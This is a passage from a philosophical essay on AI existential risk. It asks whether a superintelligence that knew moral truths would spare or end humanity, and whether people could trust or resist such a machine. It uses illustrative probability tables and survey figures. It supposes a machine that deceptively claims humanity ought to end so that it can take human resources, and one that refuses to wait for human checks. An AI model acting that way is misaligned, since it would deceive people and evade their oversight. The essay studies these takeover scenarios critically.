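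This rests on Williams's view that nothing matters from the point of view of the universe. He thinks our values begin in human life and that no authority outside it could approve or condemn them. He especially criticizes the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He writes that doing this even for a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that people who guided their actions by it would annihilate the planet. Savulescu and Peter Singer both reply that such an observer would also take on the world's happiness, and Singer says only an extreme pessimist would expect annihilation. Grau suggests that a sane and decent person might find the suffering too much to bear, whatever joys came with it. A superintelligence need not react as a person would, so we can learn little from this dispute about what it would do. But the dispute does explain why Williams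 would not defer to a machine just because it was impartial.

A moral realist can't accept all of this, because she thinks some moral claims are true whatever humans value. She can still hold that humans morally ought to be loyal to humanity. This loyalty would give them an agent-relative reason, one that applies to them but not necessarily to a machine, so they could be right to resist a machine even if it was right to replace them.

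People have defended loyalty to their own race in much the same words. In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former teacher, McMahan agrees that special relationships can justify favouring someone, but says that more significant relationships justify more. The bond between parent and child justifies a great deal. McMahan counts belonging to the same species among the least significant relationships, along with belonging to the same race. He also says that such bonds affect our reasons to help people much more than our reasons not to harm them. A woman may save her own child before a stranger's, but her reason not to kill the stranger's child is almost as strong as her reason not to kill her own.

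McMahan's argument is about how we treat animals. Applied to the aliens, it implies that loyalty wouldn't entitle us to kill peaceful visitors, or conscious machines, to gain some advantage for humans. But the resisters are defending themselves, so they needn't rely on loyalty alone. Suppose a pilot is justified in bombing an arms factory, although the explosion will kill a family next door. Philosophers disagree about whether the family may shoot him down, but it is far from obvious that they must let him kill them. If they may shoot, then victims can be entitled to resist an act even when it is right, and Dung's conclusion doesn't follow automatically.

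Williams has his own reasons for denying that our attachment to humanity is like racism. Racists who try to justify themselves usually rationalise, for example by making false claims about intelligence, whereas "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Also, unlike oppressed people, other animals can't argue with us about how we treat them. Williams recognises that this second difference doesn't apply to the aliens, and it wouldn't apply to an AI either.

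His comparison with a threatened people gives him a better answer. We condemn racial loyalty mainly because it has led people to dominate and mistreat others. We are much slower to condemn a small nation that refuses to disappear, even if its powerful neighbour has better schools and fairer courts. Humans facing a superintelligence would be in the small nation's position. The comparison defends their refusal to disappear, but it would not justify mistreating machines in their power.

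Savulescu objects that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends on facts about chromosomes and interbreeding. He imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon, and thinks we wouldn't much mind. Grau replies that we would still regard them as human beings, because the everyday idea of a human being isn't biological. This answers Savulescu, but it makes loyalty a less dependable defence against replacement. If we could regard silicon neighbours as our own kind, our grandchildren might feel the same about machines they grew up with, and see nothing disloyal in leaving the world to the machines.

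Singer thinks we should give up such loyalties and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing humanity. But if that really were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, he would side with the judge.

*When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (Torres, 2014) describes a superintelligence that enjoys torturing and killing people so intensely that its pleasure outweighs all the happiness humanity would gain by surviving. A simple utilitarian would have to say that we shouldn't unplug it. This AI has a great capacity for pleasure but isn't trying to do what is right. Most people who hear the story will conclude that simple utilitarianism is false, and will be more confident of that than of any argument for the theory. They might reasonably respond the same way to a machine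 that told them humanity should end.

### Is the machine right, or is it faulty?

Suppose that people try to build a moral AI, and it announces that humanity ought to end. They could treat this as a discovery about morality, much as they would believe a good astronomer who reported a new comet. Or they could treat it as a sign that something had gone wrong with the machine. D'Alessandro points out that we can't be more confident that an AI is following the true morality than we are that all of these things are true together:

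1. The moral rules that its makers tried to give it are correct.
2. Their training method reliably gave it those rules.
3. It can apply the rules correctly to particular cases.
4. Where it can't apply them directly, it can correctly estimate what they imply.

The chance that several claims are all true can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one is true. If we are 95% sure of the last three but only 60% sure that the rules are correct, we can be at most 60% sure of all four. The figure is usually lower. For example, if the four claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.

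A machine that fails on one of these points could still reach the right verdict by luck, and we might have other evidence for that verdict. But if our only reason to accept the verdict is that the machine reached it, we should trust the verdict no more than we trust the machine.

The announcement should also change how much we trust the machine. Suppose that beforehand we think there is a 66% chance that it is sound, and a 1% chance that humanity ought to end. A sound machine will announce that humanity should end only if that is true. A faulty machine, let us say, will announce it 10% of the time whether or not it is true. Out of 10,000 equally likely possibilities, we would then expect:

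| Machine | Possibilities | Announces that humanity should end |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6,600 | 66 |
| Faulty | 3,400 | 340 |

Only 66 of the 406 announcements come from a sound machine, so hearing the announcement should lower our estimate of the chance that the machine is sound from 66% to about 16%. It should also raise our estimate of the chance that humanity ought to end from 1% to about 17%, which includes a few cases in which a faulty machine is right by luck. The announcement is therefore some evidence that humanity ought to end, and we shouldn't ignore it, but on these figures the machine is probably faulty.

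If we had instead been 99% sure that the machine was sound, the chance that it was right would be about 91%. But someone who had put the chance that humanity ought to end at one in 10,000 would still think the machine was probably faulty, even if they had also been 99% sure that it was sound. Two sensible people could hear the same announcement, and one might believe it while the other concluded that the machine was faulty, because they started with different beliefs.

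A faulty machine might say this more often than the assumed 10% of the time. A machine that wanted our land and energy for its own purposes would have a good reason to claim that morality required our extinction, if it expected us to believe it and give up. So its honesty belongs on the list as well. A friendly machine could also be wrong. Torres notes that a superintelligent AI that wanted us to flourish might still push us into extinction through a stupid mistake.

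The people listening to this superintelligence can't simply assume that it knows the moral truth and acts on it, though an optimist can reply that the scenario stipulates this. Even if it were perfectly good, they could have excellent grounds for doubting it. If it worked out morality for itself, they would no longer need to trust the rules its makers chose, but they would need to trust that it had found the truth and cared about it.

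People could ask the AI for its reasons instead of taking its word. This works well in mathematics, where someone who distrusts the author of a proof can check each step. It is harder in ethics, because we judge principles partly by whether we can accept what they imply, and few conclusions are harder to accept than that everyone should die. D'Alessandro thinks that if an AI threatened us with extinction, doubting its morality would be at least as reasonable as doubting our own judgement. Slave owners could have dismissed arguments for abolition in the same way, so this response can protect a prejudice. But people who doubt a moral argument can still keep discussing it, as a slave owner could have done by listening to the people he had enslaved.

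We might look for evidence that doesn't depend on how we feel about our own extinction. We could check whether the AI's principles have sensible implications when human survival isn't at stake, and whether AIs built by different people in different ways reach the same conclusion. Neither test would be decisive. Because of the problem of moral extension, a principle could pass the first test and still imply that humanity should end, and AIs that learnt from the same human writing might all make the same mistake.

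Such tests take time, and D'Alessandro's point about irreversibility is a reason to wait for the results. Even a total utilitarian who thinks a 17% chance is enough, given how much future happiness is at stake, should want a short delay if it would do little harm and could show whether the machine was faulty. A good machine would understand that people couldn't yet tell it apart from a bad one. If it refused to wait and couldn't explain the hurry, they would have one more reason to think it was faulty.

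## How likely is it that all the premises hold together?

The argument that a superintelligence would spare humanity has four premises: moral truths exist, the machine would know them, it would act on them, and acting on them would leave humanity alive. Someone can think each premise more likely than not and still expect the argument to fail, because all four must be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%.

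### What philosophers believe

Surveys of philosophers might give better figures. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. It followed a 2009 survey and seems to be the most recent. Dung gives the results for specialists in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks whether there are moral truths and what they are like. Of these, 65% accept or lean towards moral realism and 26% anti-realism. They are more evenly divided about moral motivation, with 41% for internalism and 45% for externalism.

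Philosophers as a whole are divided too. In the survey, 41% favour internalism about moral motivation and 39% favour externalism. In comparable departments, externalism overtook internalism between 2009 and 2020. But the philosophers who answered both times were evenly split in both years, so the shift seems to have come from new respondents rather than from people changing their minds.

A survey like this measures how many philosophers support realism but not how confident they are, so a result of 65% doesn't mean that realism has a 65% chance of being true. If a hundred philosophers each thought realism 55% likely, they might all say that they leaned towards it, and the survey would show 100% support.

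Experts may also have chosen their subject because of what they already believed. Among philosophers of religion who picked a side, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Philosophers of religion may know the arguments better, but religious people are probably also more likely to take up the subject. Believing in moral truths might also draw people to metaethics, though any effect looks small, since 62% of all the philosophers who answered were moral realists.

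The survey questions also differ from the premises. Internalists claim only that a moral judgement brings *some* motivation, which is less than the argument needs. Bourget and Chalmers did not ask whether a perfectly moral agent would leave humanity alive or whether moral truths can be known, though Dung says scepticism about moral knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates.

Even if the shares were probabilities, we could multiply them only if the views were unrelated. Suppose 65 out of 100 metaethicists are realists and 41 are internalists. If the views were unrelated, we would expect about 27 people to hold both, but the number could be anything from 6 to 41. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the number below 27. He cites no data for this, but there is an obvious reason to expect it. People who think moral judgements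 express attitudes can easily explain why those judgements motivate us, and they are not usually realists.

Whether the premises themselves go together, as opposed to people's opinions about them, depends on what kind of realism is true. If there are moral facts of Smith's kind, which depend on what all fully rational agents would want, a rational machine would have some motivation to act on them. If they are of Brink's kind, such a machine could have no motivation to act on them. So finding out that realism was true could make the motivation premise either more or less likely, depending on how we found out.

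### An illustrative calculation

We can allow for these connections by estimating the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The figures below are made up to show how the calculation works, and nobody has good evidence for any of them. The cautious column uses 65% for realism only because it is a convenient starting point.

| Premise, supposing the ones above it are true | Cautious estimate | Chance that all hold so far | Optimistic estimate | Chance that all hold so far |
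|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral truths exist | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A superintelligence would know them | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Its knowledge would motivate it decisively | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Acting on them would leave humanity alive | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

On the cautious estimates, the argument has about a 9% chance of working. An optimist who gives every premise at least an 80% chance still gets only 62%.

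On the cautious estimates, the chance that the first three premises are true and the fourth is false is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 6%. In these cases the machine knows the moral truth and obeys it, and humanity ends as a result. For instance, if morality requires maximising pleasure, the machine turns us into hedonium. The 6% may be slightly too high, because if morality merely *permitted* the machine to end humanity, the machine's other goals would determine whether humanity survived.

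In the remaining 84% of cases, moral knowledge doesn't determine what the machine does. There may be no moral truths (35%), the machine may fail to discover them (13%), or it may know them but act on something else (36%).

Some realists think that reasoning mostly makes a mind's beliefs fit together better, and a moral outlook can be coherent and still false. If they are right, the 13% may not be too high, even for a mind much better than ours at every kind of reasoning.

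The estimate for survival also depends on why the machine is motivated to act morally. Suppose Gewirth was right, and every agent must respect other agents' freedom and well-being or contradict itself. Then the morality that motivates the machine protects anyone who counts as an agent, and we might put the chance of survival at 90%. Suppose instead that the machine is motivated because anyone who experiences pleasure sees that it is worth producing. That is a good explanation of how a machine could come to care about something besides paperclips, but the machine would care about pleasure, and it could produce more pleasure without us. We might then put the chance of survival at 30%. If the two explanations are equally likely, the average is the 60% in the table. Someone who defends the motivation premise by appealing to pleasure should therefore use a lower estimate for survival than someone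 who appeals to Gewirth.

The 0.65 probability for moral realism describes our ignorance about whether it is true. If it is true, it presumably could not have been false, unlike the result of a coin toss. Häggström says in a footnote that it is unclear how best to handle such claims, though he thinks a rough argument can do without an answer. Someone might reasonably bet at ten to one against a large number being prime before checking it, even though the answer can't vary. The 0.65 is harder to justify than those odds, because mathematicians know how common primes are, but nobody knows how often metaethical theories are true.

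### When moral motivation makes a machine more dangerous

The two premises that matter most for survival can combine in four ways. The table assumes that moral truths exist and that the machine knows them.

| | Obeying the moral truth leaves humanity alive | Obeying the moral truth ends humanity |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowing the moral truth motivates the machine decisively** | Humanity survives, even if the designers gave the machine a terrible goal | Humanity ends, even if the designers gave the machine a harmless goal |
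| **It doesn't** | The outcome depends on the machine's goals. The goal of doing what is right would be safe | The outcome depends on the machine's goals. The goal of doing what is right would be fatal, but designers could choose another |

People who hope that a superintelligence will be good usually picture the top left box, while people who worry about paperclips picture the bottom row. The top right box, where moral knowledge motivates the machine but morality doesn't protect humans, is the worst for us. Careful engineers could protect us in either box of the bottom row, but their work would be useless in the top right, because even a machine given the goal of looking after people would drop it once it understood ethics. So anyone who suspects that morality doesn't protect humans should hope that Hume was right and moral knowledge can't motivate a machine by itself.

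How much the motivation premise helps us depends on what would happen without it. Let *d* be the chance that a superintelligence ends humanity when moral knowledge doesn't decide what it does. On the cautious estimates, the total chance that it ends humanity is

0.16 × 0.4 + 0.84 × *d*

The first part comes from machines that obey a morality fatal to us, and the second from machines that follow whatever other goals they have. If moral knowledge never motivated any machine decisively, the chance would be *d*.

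| Chance of extinction when moral knowledge doesn't decide (*d*) | Total chance on the cautious estimates |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% |

The possibility that a machine would be compelled to do right should slightly reassure someone who expects engineers to fail, and so puts *d* at 90%, but slightly worry someone who expects them to succeed, and puts *d* at 10%. The worry is that a machine that would have been safe might discover a moral reason to get rid of us. The possibility makes no difference to the risk when *d* equals the chance that a compelling morality would be fatal, which is 40% here. So people who are relaxed about AI because they trust the engineers can't take further reassurance from the moral argument unless they are also fairly sure that morality protects humans.

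### Does the possibility reduce the risk?

Häggström doubts what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order, the thesis that every sufficiently intelligent agent would do what is right, but he thinks we should give it a probability above zero and below one. The chance that it is true lowers the probability of a catastrophe, but not to zero. Since a risk is a chance that something will go wrong, he concludes that superintelligence remains an existential risk.

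He says that "nonzero" doesn't mean tiny, and that he is not asking anyone to worry about a minute chance of an enormous disaster. He estimates the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%.

His conclusion that a risk remains seems right, but the claim that the Tall Order *lowers* the risk needs a further assumption. At this point he treats the Tall Order as defeating the case for worrying about AI and leaves out the hedonium case. If morality might require extinction, the Tall Order could raise the risk instead, as the calculation shows for anyone who puts *d* below 40%. This makes it even harder to argue that the Tall Order removes the danger. (His 10% isn't an estimate of *d*, because it also covers the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence this century.)

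A more hopeful online essayist expects a superintelligence to see that pleasure is more worth pursuing than paperclips. The essayist puts the chance of moral realism at about 85%, but still gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true because of other doubts, such as whether a machine might become good only at achieving its goals and not at choosing them. The essayist puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%, and warns against complacency because the argument relies on controversial philosophy. Still, the essayist thinks somebody who was 99% sure that AI would kill everyone should lower their estimate to about 50%.

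That drop is too large if we want to know whether humans will live, because it counts every case in which the orthogonality thesis is false as one in which we survive. Suppose there is a 40% chance in those cases that an AI acting morally would wipe us out. The chance of extinction is then half of 40% plus half of 99%, or about 70%. The essayist would answer that we needn't worry about being killed if killing us is objectively good, but that doesn't make our extinction any less likely.

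### The realist's wager

The same essayist also argues that if moral realism is false, nothing matters, so it isn't bad if everyone dies, and we can ignore that possibility when we decide what to worry about. The essayist gives this argument a 50% chance of being correct, and so halves the 15% chance that realism is false to 7.5% and treats realism as 92.5% likely.

The main objection is that things can matter to people even if moral realism is false. A mother who stops believing in objective moral truths still cares whether her daughter lives, and has as much reason as before to fasten the child's seat belt. Häggström, who is very sceptical about moral realism, says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He also cites Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral judgements express attitudes and is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stamp on babies. Neither was answering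 the wager, but both show that people can reject realism without thinking that nothing matters.

A defender can reply that the mother merely *wants* her daughter to live, and that without objective values, wanting this gives her no real reason to do anything. That may be true, but then she has no real reason to ignore what she wants either. The wager is supposed to show that she should disregard the possibilities without objective values, but if she has no reasons at all in those possibilities, she does nothing wrong by caring about them anyway.

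The 92.5% also can't be used to predict what a superintelligence will do, because a bet can give us a reason to act as if realism were true without making realism more likely. If there are no moral truths, a superintelligence won't discover any, and it will pursue its other goals even if its victims' deaths don't matter objectively.

Suppose we accept the wager anyway and consider only the cases in which realism is true. The cautious estimates for the other premises then give a 14% chance that the machine is compelled to do right and spares us, and a 10% chance that it is compelled to do right and ends humanity. In the other 76% of cases, what happens to us still depends on the machine's goals.
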